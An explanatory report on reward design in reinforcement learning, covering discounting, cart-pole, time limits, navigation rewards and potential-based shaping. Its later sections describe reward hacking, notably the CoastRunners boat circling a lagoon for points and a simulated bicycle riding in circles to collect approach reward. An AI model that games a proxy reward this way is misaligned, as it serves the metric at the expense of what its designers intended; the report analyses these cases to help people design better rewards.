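# What a Reward Function Can Express: Goals, Endless Tasks and the Difficulty of Specifying Them

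## Rewards, returns and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. A designer arranges for the program to receive a number, called the reward, after each action, but nobody shows it the right action. The program adjusts its behavior to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, and robots that walk. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called its environment.

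The designer uses the reward to state what the agent should achieve. Researchers still argue over whether one number per step is enough to express every task, and over how hard it is to choose the right numbers.

### A robot that collects cans

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A state is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice, and this robot has only two, high battery and low battery. On a high battery it can search for cans or wait in place for someone to bring one. On a low battery it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery is restored to full.

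Sutton and Barto leave the rates as symbols. For a numerical example, suppose that a search collects two cans on average and a wait collects one. Suppose also that a search leaves a high battery low half the time and runs a low battery flat half the time, and that no cans are collected on a step when the battery runs flat.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has six policies without randomness (two choices when the battery is high times three when it is low), and four of them are enough here: search when high and recharge when low; search when high and wait when low; always wait; and always search.

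The robot's reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A bonus for the tenth can of the day would not be Markov, because the state is the battery level and doesn't include a count of cans. The designer could fix this by adding a can counter to the state. Sutton and Barto also treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

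### Adding up the rewards

The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Since chance plays a part, the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen.

How to take the sum depends on whether the task ends. An episodic task ends, and the agent then starts again. If the robot works in shifts that each finish when it docks for the night, for instance, the return is the total reward for the shift. A continuing task never ends, so a plain total may fail to rank policies. A robot that always waits earns 1 per step, while one that always searches earns 0.75 per step after the penalties for rescues. Waiting is the better policy, but the sum cannot show this because both totals are infinite.

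The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The return becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and this stays finite for any γ below 1, provided the rewards themselves have a bound. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Sutton and Barto bring episodic tasks under the same formula by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that yields only zeros.

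For the policy that searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, let H be the expected return from a high battery and L the expected return from a low one. Searching earns a reward of 2 and is equally likely to leave the battery high or low, so H = 2 + 0.9(½H + ½L). Recharging earns nothing and returns the battery to high, so L = 0.9H. Solving these equations gives H ≈ 13.8. The same method works for the other policies.

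| Policy | Expected return from a high battery (γ = 0.9) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.8 | 1.33 |
| Search when high, wait when low | 11.8 | 1.00 |
| Always wait | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Always search | 8.8 | 0.75 |

The discount factor γ is part of the task, because changing it can change which policy is best. Recharging takes a step in which the robot collects no cans, and the benefit comes only later. With these numbers, recharging on a low battery is better than waiting only if γ is above 2/3. If a designer set γ to 0.5, the best policy would be to search until the battery is low and then stand still forever.

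The last column of the table shows the average reward, the long-run reward per step, which is an alternative to the discounted return for continuing tasks. It doesn't need γ, but it is unaffected by anything that happens before the robot settles into a routine. Searching until the battery is low and then waiting forever therefore only ties with waiting from the start, although it collects more cans. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) fits episodic totals, discounted returns and average reward into one formula by letting the discount vary from step to step. In this account, the designer's preferences determine which of these forms to use, just as they determine the rewards.

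### The reward hypothesis

The use of a single number for every kind of goal rests on a conjecture called the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Papers usually cite two origins for it, a 2004 web page by Richard Sutton and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman. Bowling and colleagues attribute the hypothesis to Sutton, but Sutton and Barto credit Littman with suggesting it.

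The hypothesis matters because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and if every goal is a reward to maximize, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The worked cases come before the verdict because they make it easier to judge whether the hypothesis is true. Testing it also requires deciding what it would take for a reward to capture a goal, and researchers have given more than one answer.

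### What counts as expressing a task

The weakest answer identifies a task with one wanted policy. A reward expresses the task if the wanted policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Under this definition, a reward can express almost any task. Suppose the wanted policy is deterministic (it involves no randomness) and depends only on the current state. The agent can be given a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action this policy would take, and 0 otherwise. In a continuing task, the wanted policy then receives 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a version of this construction and regard the question as close to trivial under this definition.

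Their version gives a reward of 0 for a wanted action and −1 for any other. In a task that never ends, using 1 and 0 instead would not change which policy is best, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. When episodes end, the choice can change the best policy. Suppose the robot can also dock for the night when its battery is low, and the wanted policy is to search when the battery is high and dock when it is low. With rewards of 1 and 0, docking earns a single 1 and ends the episode, whereas recharging earns 0 but lets the robot go on to earn more rewards by searching. At γ = 0.9, docking is worth 1 from a low battery and recharging every time is worth about 6.2, so the best policy never docks. With rewards of 0 and −1, the wanted policy is optimal because it earns 0 and no policy can earn more.

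A worse defect of the construction, which no choice of reward values can fix, is that the designer must already know the right action in every state to write the reward down. A designer who knows that has little need of a learner. The construction therefore proves that a reward exists but doesn't help the designer find one. It also doesn't work for policies that need randomness. As Skalse and Abate note, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

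A designer would often accept any of several policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every policy in the set is optimal and no policy outside it is. The paper also considers a looser version, in which the acceptable policies need only be close to optimal and better than all the unacceptable ones. For the robot, the set might contain the two policies that search on a high battery and do not search on a low one. One reward that expresses this set gives −1 for waiting on a high battery, −1 for searching on a low one, and 0 for everything else. For some other sets, no Markov reward does this, which will matter when the report assesses the reward hypothesis.

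Under the strictest definition, a task is a ranking of all policies from best to worst. A reward expresses the task only if ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order. From here on, "express" without qualification has this meaning.

The main reason to want a reward that does more than identify the best policy is that learners seldom reach it. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the computers of their day. Skalse and Abate argue from the same kind of limit that a reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly if training is going to stop at one of them.

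The robot shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the designer wants it to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, and gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches this policy and 0 for each that does not. Starting from a high battery, with γ = 0.9, the wanted policy returns 10, always searching returns 5.5, searching and then waiting returns 1.8, and always waiting returns 0. This reward correctly ranks the wanted policy first but puts the others in the wrong order. Always searching, which runs the battery flat on one step in four, came last in the table above but comes second here. An agent that fell a little short under this reward could therefore settle on the policy the designer likes least and still get a score that looks respectable.

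Abel and colleagues make a related point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. A designer who specifies only the goal, or only the best route to it, has not specified whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Designers don't have a complete ranking of policies in mind for realistic tasks. The robot has six deterministic policies, but the number grows exponentially with the number of states, and a designer could compare only a small fraction of them. Abel and colleagues allow for this by accepting partial rankings, in which the designer marks some policies as better than others and leaves the other comparisons open. In practice, probably only the order among the policies that training might produce matters.

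### Defining the task and guiding the learner

The reward defines the task, but it must also guide learning, because the agent uses it as feedback to improve. Abel and colleagues, who trace the distinction between these two roles to a 2011 thesis by Jonathan Sorg, compare the guidance to a trail of bread crumbs.

A reward that defines a task well may guide learning badly, and vice versa. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) use chess as an example. A reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise defines the aim of the game, but a beginner makes many moves before getting any feedback. Adding 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen provides feedback much sooner, but the best policy may no longer be the one that wins. Sutton and Barto warn that the agent might learn to take pieces even if it loses the game. They advise designers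 to put knowledge of how to play into the agent's initial policy or initial estimates of future return, rather than into the reward.

Designers have a reason to ignore the advice. A reward that arrives only on success is sparse, and an agent that never happens to succeed learns nothing from it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats this as a design problem in its own right, in which a teacher replaces the original reward with a more informative one to speed up learning. Extra reward that serves only as guidance is called shaping reward, and the navigation tasks discussed later show when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

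An experiment by Abel and colleagues gives some idea of how much a reward can guide learning. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, to train agents on a grid with a goal and a fire, where a move slips sideways 35% of the time. They compared the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with one computed from a set of two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the computed reward quickly learned one of the two policies, while those trained on the usual reward fell slightly short, apparently because it makes somewhat different policies optimal. The speed is less impressive than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, the computed reward was built from the policies the agents were meant to learn.

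### Three questions for every case

A suitable reward may exist but be hard to find, and even one that is easy to find may be hard to learn from. A reward for copying a desired policy gives feedback on every action, which makes it about as easy to learn from as a reward can be, but only someone who already has the policy can write it. Anyone can write a win-or-lose reward for chess in one line, but it is hard to learn from.

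Even for the can-collecting robot, the designer can choose the wrong penalty for a rescue, set here at −3. A rescue ends with a full battery, so if the penalty is too small, being rescued becomes a convenient way to recharge. With the numbers used here, once the penalty is less than about three quarters of the reward for one can, the best policy is to keep searching until the battery dies. The mathematics doesn't determine the right penalty. Abel and colleagues quote a similar complaint from Littman and his coauthors, about the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork that lands on the floor.

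*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's true preferences as one reward function and has the agent optimize another, a proxy that only approximates the first because the true preferences are too complex to write down exactly. In this model, a perfect reward function may well exist even though the designer cannot specify it.

For each task that follows, from balancing a pole to writing software, we therefore ask whether a suitable reward exists, whether a designer can find it, and whether a learner can learn from it.

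## Pole balancing

A pole is hinged to a cart that moves along a short track. The agent has to keep the pole upright, and it can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). The agent fails if the pole tips past a set angle or the cart reaches the end of the track.

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers used the problem in 1968 to test a learning program called BOXES, which divided the possible states into boxes and learned which way to push in each. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, returned to it with a learner made of two simple units that adapt together. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that this learner's only training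 information is a signal that arrives when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track, so it is never told that upright is better than tilted. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, describe the balancing as "a by-product of avoiding a cost signal". They ran the 1983 controller on a real cart and pole, and its performance improved as it learned.

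### Two rewards for one task

Sutton and Barto define the task in two ways. In the episodic version, each attempt is an episode, and the agent receives +1 for every step on which it does not fail. This is a survival reward, which the agent receives for staying in operation, whatever else it does. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up. In the continuing version, someone sets the pole upright after each failure and the agent carries on. The agent receives −1 on each failure and 0 at all other times, with a discount factor γ below 1.

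Let K be the number of steps the agent gets through before the step on which it fails. Under the second reward, the first K rewards are 0 and the next is −1. The −1 comes after K steps of delay, so the return is

−γᴷ

which rises toward 0 as K grows. Strictly, the continuing version also includes the penalties for all later failures. If every attempt starts in the same way and the policy stays fixed, these don't change the order of the policies, so we can treat each attempt as an episode of its own.

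Now apply the same discount to the survival reward. The agent collects +1 on each of K steps, and the return is a geometric sum:

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this equals 100 + 100 × (−γᴷ), so the survival return is 100 times the failure return, plus 100. The same relation holds between expected returns, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way, including policies whose attempts vary in length.

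The failure reward needs a discount, though. With γ = 1, a policy that drops the pole after 10 steps gets a return of −1, and so does one that drops it after 10,000. The undiscounted return measures only the probability of ever failing. If gusts of air or imprecise motors make every policy fail eventually, all of them get −1 and the reward can't be used to rank them. The survival reward works well without a discount in that case, but it gives an infinite return to any policy that never fails.

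### An attitude to risk that nobody chose

Discounting keeps returns finite, but it can also change how the rewards rank imperfect policies. Suppose γ = 0.99, policy A always fails after exactly 100 steps, and policy B fails after either 10 or 220 steps with equal probability. B keeps the pole up for 115 steps on average, so it ranks higher on the undiscounted survival reward. But B's expected discounted failure return is −½(0.904 + 0.110) = −0.507, while A's is −0.366, so A ranks higher with discounting.

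| Policy | Average steps before failure | −1 at failure, no discount | −1 at failure, γ = 0.99 | +1 per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails after 100 steps | 100 | −1 | −0.366 | 63.4 |
| B: fails after 10 or 220 steps | 115 | −1 | −0.507 | 49.3 |
| C: fails after 10 steps or never | infinite | −0.5 | −0.452 | 54.8 |
| D: never fails | infinite | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A ranks above B because −γᴷ is a concave function of K, so each further step of balancing adds less to the return than the step before. Going from 10 steps to 100 raises the return by 0.538, while the longer stretch from 100 to 220 raises it by only 0.256. B's good attempts therefore can't make up for its bad ones. An agent maximizing this return is averse to risk in how long the pole stays up, and would accept a reliable 68 steps in place of B's average of 115. Even policy C ranks below A, although half of its attempts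 go on forever.

How risk-averse the agent is depends on γ. At γ = 0.999, B ranks above A, with −0.896 against −0.905, and the order switches at about γ = 0.997. Someone who raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more farsighted would also make it more willing to gamble, perhaps without noticing.

There is a reading on which the preference for A is perfectly sensible. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that something unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut, ends the attempt. The expected number of steps with the pole up is then 63.4 for A and 49.3 for B, exactly the discounted survival returns. A designer who expects interruptions at that rate should want γ = 0.99. A designer who expects none, and wants the pole to stay up as long as possible on average, has written down a different task from the one intended. (Average reward, which the elevator case takes up, would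 put B first.)

A policy that never fails is optimal for any γ between 0 and 1, but the attitude to risk matters when every policy eventually fails, or when training stops before the agent has found one that doesn't. The power grid example raises the more general question of whether a designer could choose that attitude deliberately by choosing different rewards.

### Learning from a signal that comes late

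The push that caused the pole to fall may have come many steps earlier. The 1983 learner handles this delay with two units, one that chooses the pushes and a critic that learns to predict the return from each state. A push that moves the pole from a promising state to a worse one therefore gets a bad evaluation immediately, long before the pole falls.

The critic could wait for an attempt to end and compare its prediction with what happened, but there is a quicker way. After each step it moves its estimate for the state it has just left toward

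reward received + γ × estimated value of the next state

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the critic uses one estimate to correct another. When the agent fails, there is no next state, so the critic leaves out the second term. Over many attempts, information about failure spreads backward, first to the states just before a fall, then to the states before those. The agent can therefore learn from a reward that is nearly always 0, at least in a problem with four state variables and a pole that an untrained agent drops often.

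### Time limits

An agent that learned never to fail would keep the same attempt going forever, so experimenters stop each attempt after a fixed number of steps and start again. This also gives the agent more varied experience. But experimenters can easily make the mistake of treating this cutoff like any other ending and leaving out the estimated value of the next state.

With the survival reward, that amounts to treating the cut-off as a failure. If an agent balances perfectly and γ = 0.99, its state is always worth 100, because it could go on collecting +1 forever. At the cut-off, however, the critic's target is 1. The state doesn't include a clock, so it doesn't distinguish the last step from any other in which the pole is upright, and the critic averages the two targets. If we treat "upright" as a single state for simplicity and set the limit at 500 steps, one update in 500 has the wrong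 target, and the estimate settles at about 83. With a limit of 200, it settles at about 67.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this confusion depends on the agent's own behavior. The cut-off looks to the agent like a random chance of ending, which is highest in the states it occupies most. For a good pole balancer, those are the upright ones. In several of their simulated control tasks, the standard learner performed about as well as a corrected one at first but then stopped improving, because an agent runs into the time limit more often as it gets better. Without discounting, the standard learner often failed badly, because the rewards missing from its targets were then much larger.

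The failure reward goes wrong in the opposite direction. An attempt that reaches the time limit has earned only zeros, so if the program adds nothing for the future, the agent gets the same return as a policy that never fails, even if the pole was already toppling. The two rewards rank policies the same way when attempts run to their natural end, but can rank them differently when the time limit counts as an ending. Suppose the limit is 100 steps. One policy always fails after 85 steps, and another fails after 60 steps half the time and otherwise reaches the limit. With γ = 0.99, the first policy has the higher expected return under the survival reward (57.4 to 54.3), but the second has the higher expected return under the failure reward (−0.274 to −0.426).

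The right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If people want the best performance over a fixed period, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the state, as a designer might add a can counter for the recycling robot. They trained agents on a simulated pole and cart with a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent given the remaining time learned that the expected return falls as the end approaches, while the agent without it learned one constant value for the whole attempt.

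If the time limit is only for convenience, the program should keep the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, and drop it only when the agent has failed. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. After training on attempts of only 200 steps, the agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

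Hopper also shows why the two corrections are not interchangeable. An agent that knew how much time remained learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall had the simulation continued. This is the best policy for a fixed period, but it works poorly for hopping indefinitely. A third agent, trained with neither correction and without discounting, learned to stay in place. Hopper's reward includes a bonus for each step the robot remains up, which the agent could collect by standing still. Survival is the whole task in pole balancing, but when a task also requires something else, a survival reward can lead an agent to do nothing but survive.

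### Cart-pole in current software

Many people first meet the problem through Gymnasium, a free collection of test environments maintained by the Farama Foundation, and its predecessor Gym. For years, Gym mainly signaled the end of an attempt with a single flag called "done", which covered both failures and timeouts. A separate entry recorded the cause, but many users didn't know about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular algorithm that estimates returns with a neural network, handled time limits correctly. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning incorrect for this reason. The software now reports "terminated" and "truncated" separately, but the program that trains the agent has to treat them differently.

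Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the current environment, gives limits of 12 degrees for the pole's angle and 2.4 units from the center for the cart's position. An attempt stops after 500 steps if the agent hasn't failed by then. By default, the agent receives +1 on every step, including the one on which it fails. That extra +1 doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every failed attempt. An option named after Sutton and Barto changes the reward to 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on failure.

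The documentation doesn't tie the option to any particular discount, so a user could mistakenly apply it without discounting. The expected return would then be minus the probability of failing within 500 steps, and an agent that always drops the pole at step 499 would score no better than one that always drops it at step 10. Under the default reward, the listed threshold for success is 475 out of a possible 500, so an agent can meet it on average despite an occasional early fall. Under the option, the threshold is 0, and a single failure is enough to miss it.

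### Ways of balancing that tie

Both rewards are easy to write because they depend only on failure. Two policies that never fail therefore have the same return, which is 0 under one reward and 100 under the other (with γ = 0.99), even if one holds the cart nearly still in the middle of the track and the other slams it back and forth a few centimeters from the end. The difference doesn't matter in a simulation, but on a real rig the second policy would wear out the motor, and a designer who cared about motor wear would have to include it in the reward.

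The software library PyTorchRL includes a richer reward for the same task, equal to cos θ − 0.01x² at each step, where θ is the pole's angle from vertical and x is the cart's distance from the center. The reward is 1 when the pole is upright in the middle of the track. A 12-degree tilt lowers it by about 0.02, and being at the 2.4 limit lowers it by about 0.06. A 12-degree tilt therefore reduces the reward as much as being about 1.5 units off-center, a trade-off that doesn't follow from wanting the pole to stay up. The reward also has no term for jerky movement. Sutton and Barto suggest such a term for a robot arm that moves objects, which could receive a small negative reward at each step according to how jerky its motion is.

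The same term can be added to pole balancing, but how small it needs to be depends on which of the two rewards is used. Suppose that even a good policy has to keep correcting the cart, and so incurs an average penalty of 0.02 per step. Suppose also that an agent can avoid the penalty by pushing steadily in one direction, which drops the pole after 10 steps and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, balancing forever under the survival reward returns 98 and dropping the pole returns 9.6. Under the failure reward, balancing forever returns −2 and dropping the pole returns −0.90, so the agent does better to let it fall. To get the same trade-off as under the survival reward, the penalty has to be a hundred times smaller under the failure reward.

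## Navigation

In navigation, the agent starts in one place and has to get to another. The episode ends when it arrives, whereas in pole balancing an attempt ends when the agent fails. Reaching a place is the simplest model of a goal with an end, and a designer could use the same rewards for solving a puzzle or finishing a delivery.

### Three rewards for arriving

Suppose an agent moves one square per step to reach a destination. The simplest reward is +1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Trips of 10 steps and 10,000 steps then both have a return of 1. The expected return equals the probability that the agent ever arrives, so the agent has no incentive to arrive sooner.

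Discounting makes earlier arrival better, because arriving on step n gives a return of γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.387 for arriving on step 10 and 0.135 for arriving on step 20.

The designer can instead give a reward of −1 for every step and nothing extra on arrival. Without a discount, a trip of n steps has a return of −n, so the agent minimizes the average number of steps, which is probably what most people mean by getting somewhere quickly. But a policy that gets lost forever on one trip in a million has an expected return of minus infinity, the same as a policy that never moves.

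| Policy | Average steps | +1 at goal, no discount | +1 at goal, γ = 0.9 | −1 per step, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 10 steps | 10 | 1 | 0.387 | −10 |
| Takes 3 or 21 steps, equally likely | 12 | 1 | 0.466 | −12 |
| Takes 10 steps or never arrives, equally likely | infinite | 0.5 | 0.194 | −∞ |

With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the route that takes 3 or 21 steps, although it is slower on average. Discounting makes the navigator risk-seeking about travel time, whereas it made the pole balancer risk-averse about how long the pole stayed up. A very late arrival is worth little more than no arrival, so the agent loses less on a long trip than it gains on a short one. At γ = 0.99, the reliable route again has the higher expected return, 0.914 to 0.899.

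The agent gambles because the goal reward is discounted, not because it is given on arrival. If the designer also discounts the penalty per step, the return from that penalty at γ = 0.9 is always 9 times the discounted goal return, minus 10. The two rewards then rank all policies the same way, as the two rewards for pole balancing did.

### A fire nearer than the goal

Things change when an episode can also end badly. Suppose the goal (+1) is 10 steps away in one direction and a fire (−1) is 2 steps away in the other, and every step costs c, with no discount. Walking to the goal returns 1 − 10c, and walking into the fire returns −1 − 2c. The fire is better when

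−1 − 2c > 1 − 10c, which means c > 0.25.

With a step penalty of c = 0.04, reaching the goal gives a total reward of 0.6 and walking into the fire gives −1.08, so the goal is the better option, as the designer would want. At c = 0.3, the totals are −2 and −1.6, so the best policy is to walk into the fire and avoid further penalties. The designer meant the penalty to encourage reaching the goal quickly, but it encourages ending the episode quickly in any way.

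The agent heads for the fire when the penalty per step exceeds 2 divided by the number of extra steps needed to reach the goal instead of the fire, so the threshold depends on the map. If the goal is 100 steps away and the fire is still 2 steps away, the threshold falls to about 0.02, and a penalty of 0.04, which was safe on the small map, now sends the agent into the fire.

A larger penalty for the fire solves this problem, but it also affects how cautious the agent is when it might slip. With c = 0.04, the gap of 2 between the goal and fire rewards equals the penalty for 50 steps, so the agent will walk roughly one extra step for every two percentage points it can take off the risk of burning. A designer who chooses +1, −1 and −0.04 probably doesn't have that trade-off in mind.

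Discounting without a step cost keeps the agent from preferring the fire, since reaching the goal always has a positive return and burning a negative one. But it can also make the agent too cautious. At γ = 0.9, a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003. If the route had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of falling into a fire near the start, the agent would get a higher return by standing still.

### Russell and Norvig's grid

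The best-known version of this trade-off is in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. One exit pays +1, and the square directly below it is an exit that pays −1. A move goes where the agent intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. There is no discount, and each step normally earns −0.04. Changing only that last number changes the best policy:

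| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round where the short way passes the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1 at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

When the penalty for each step is close to zero, the best policy on the square beside the −1 exit is to push against the wall until a slip carries the agent up or down, because any other move could land it in the exit.

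*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows these policies square by square and includes an exception to the first row. On that same square beside the −1 exit, the agent heads for +1 even when steps are heavily penalized, because the +1 exit is only slightly farther and is better on average.

The step penalty has to be much larger here than in the fire example before the agent gives up on the goal, because the grid is so small. The −1 exit is four steps from the start and the +1 exit is five. Without slips, saving that one step would be worthwhile only if the penalty per step were greater than 2.

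A positive reward per step defined pole balancing well, but in the grid it makes the agent avoid both exits forever.

### Why a goal reward is hard to learn from

A reward of +1 for reaching the goal, like the win-or-lose reward for chess, is easy to write but sparse. Suppose the goal is 10 squares away in a straight line over open ground, and each attempt lasts 10 steps. An agent that picks one of four directions at random at each step reaches the goal about once in a million attempts.

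Longer attempts help, but a random walk keeps doubling back, so a goal 10 times as far away takes roughly 100 times as many steps to reach. The critic from the pole-balancing section can't help yet, because it passes information backward from rewards and the agent hasn't received any. Even once the agent reaches the goal, the simplest version of the critic needs about ten arrivals before its estimate for the starting square changes.

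A penalty per step is a little easier to learn from. If all estimates start at 0, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it searches more evenly. But the penalty doesn't indicate where the goal is, so the search can still be long. With c = 0.04, taking more than 52 steps to find the goal gives a lower return than walking straight into the fire. An agent that still needs 200 steps could therefore improve its return by learning to walk into the fire, even though the short route to the goal has the highest return.

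Designers usually respond by adding rewards along the way, either for getting closer or for passing markers on the route.

### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 meters away. The agent had to balance and steer at the same time, so it had almost no chance of reaching the goal by luck. Their first experiments rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, as Klassen recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

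For example, suppose the reward is 1 per meter of approach, with no penalty for moving away, and the bicycle rides a circle with a radius of 30 meters. On each lap of about 188 meters, its distance from the goal rises from 970 to 1,030 meters and falls back again, which earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode. Without discounting, circling has earned more after 17 laps, or a little over three kilometers. Circling is also much easier to discover, since the agent never has to find the goal.

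A larger reward for reaching the goal doesn't necessarily help. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent gets −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. If future rewards aren't discounted, the agent can always do better by going back and forth once more before it collects the 100, so no best policy exists and the agent never has a reason to arrive.

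If the designer also subtracted 3 for each step in the wrong direction, going forward and back would give a total reward of −2, the same as before the extra reward.

### The boat race

The second case is the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on it. Players earn points for hitting targets laid out along the course, but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

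The agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The reward here was the score, while the task metric, the measure by which people judge the trained agent, was how well it raced. Human players score points and race well at the same time because they are trying to win, so the score looked like a fair measure of racing until an agent optimized the score alone.

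### Extra reward that leaves the ranking alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that can't cause this sort of trouble. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen sets out a proof that compares the equations for the best achievable returns, but simply adding up the extra rewards is shorter. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

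[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After t steps all that remains is

γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches 0 over time. If the episode ends, the first term is 0 because the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on its actions.

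Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount. The theorem is about optimal policies, but this equal shift preserves the ranking of all policies, so the new reward expresses the same task as the original. Klassen draws the practical consequence that a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra reward is nearly optimal without it.

### The circling agent again

In a four-step loop, the agent starts at a state with potential 0, moves closer to the goal through states with potentials 3 and 6, and returns to the start through another state with potential 3. The table compares three kinds of extra reward over one lap, with γ = 0.9.

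| Move | Pay for approach only | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| From 6 to 3 | 0 | −3 | −3.3 |
| From 3 to 0 | 0 | −3 | −3.0 |
| Discounted total for the lap | 5.7 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Discounted total for circling forever | 16.6 | 3.1 | 0 |

The bicycle's original reward was given only for moving toward the goal. Adding an equal penalty for moving away would fix the problem if there were no discounting. With γ = 0.9, however, the agent still comes out ahead on each lap, because the rewards come first and discounting shrinks the penalties that follow. If the goal were worth less than this net gain, the agent would circle instead of going to it. The γ in the formula removes exactly this gain.

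A common mistake is to forget that the end state has potential 0. Suppose there is no discount, the bicycle starts 1,000 meters from the goal, its potential is 1,000 minus its distance from the goal in meters, and a fall ends the episode. A bicycle that rides 900 meters toward the goal and then falls has collected 900 in extra reward. The last step should subtract that 900, because the potential drops from 900 to 0. If a program omits the subtraction, a fall after 900 meters scores 900 more than a fall at the start, although the original reward treats the two falls alike.

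### Choosing the potential

The theorem guarantees that the extra reward does not harm the ranking, but not that it helps the learner. A rider who reaches the goal has to give back nearly 1,000 on the last step. If the reward for arriving is only 1, the agent's first success brings a large net loss on that step, even though the total for the trip is right. Using minus the distance as the potential avoids this loss, but then a bicycle that falls over at the start line immediately receives +1,000.

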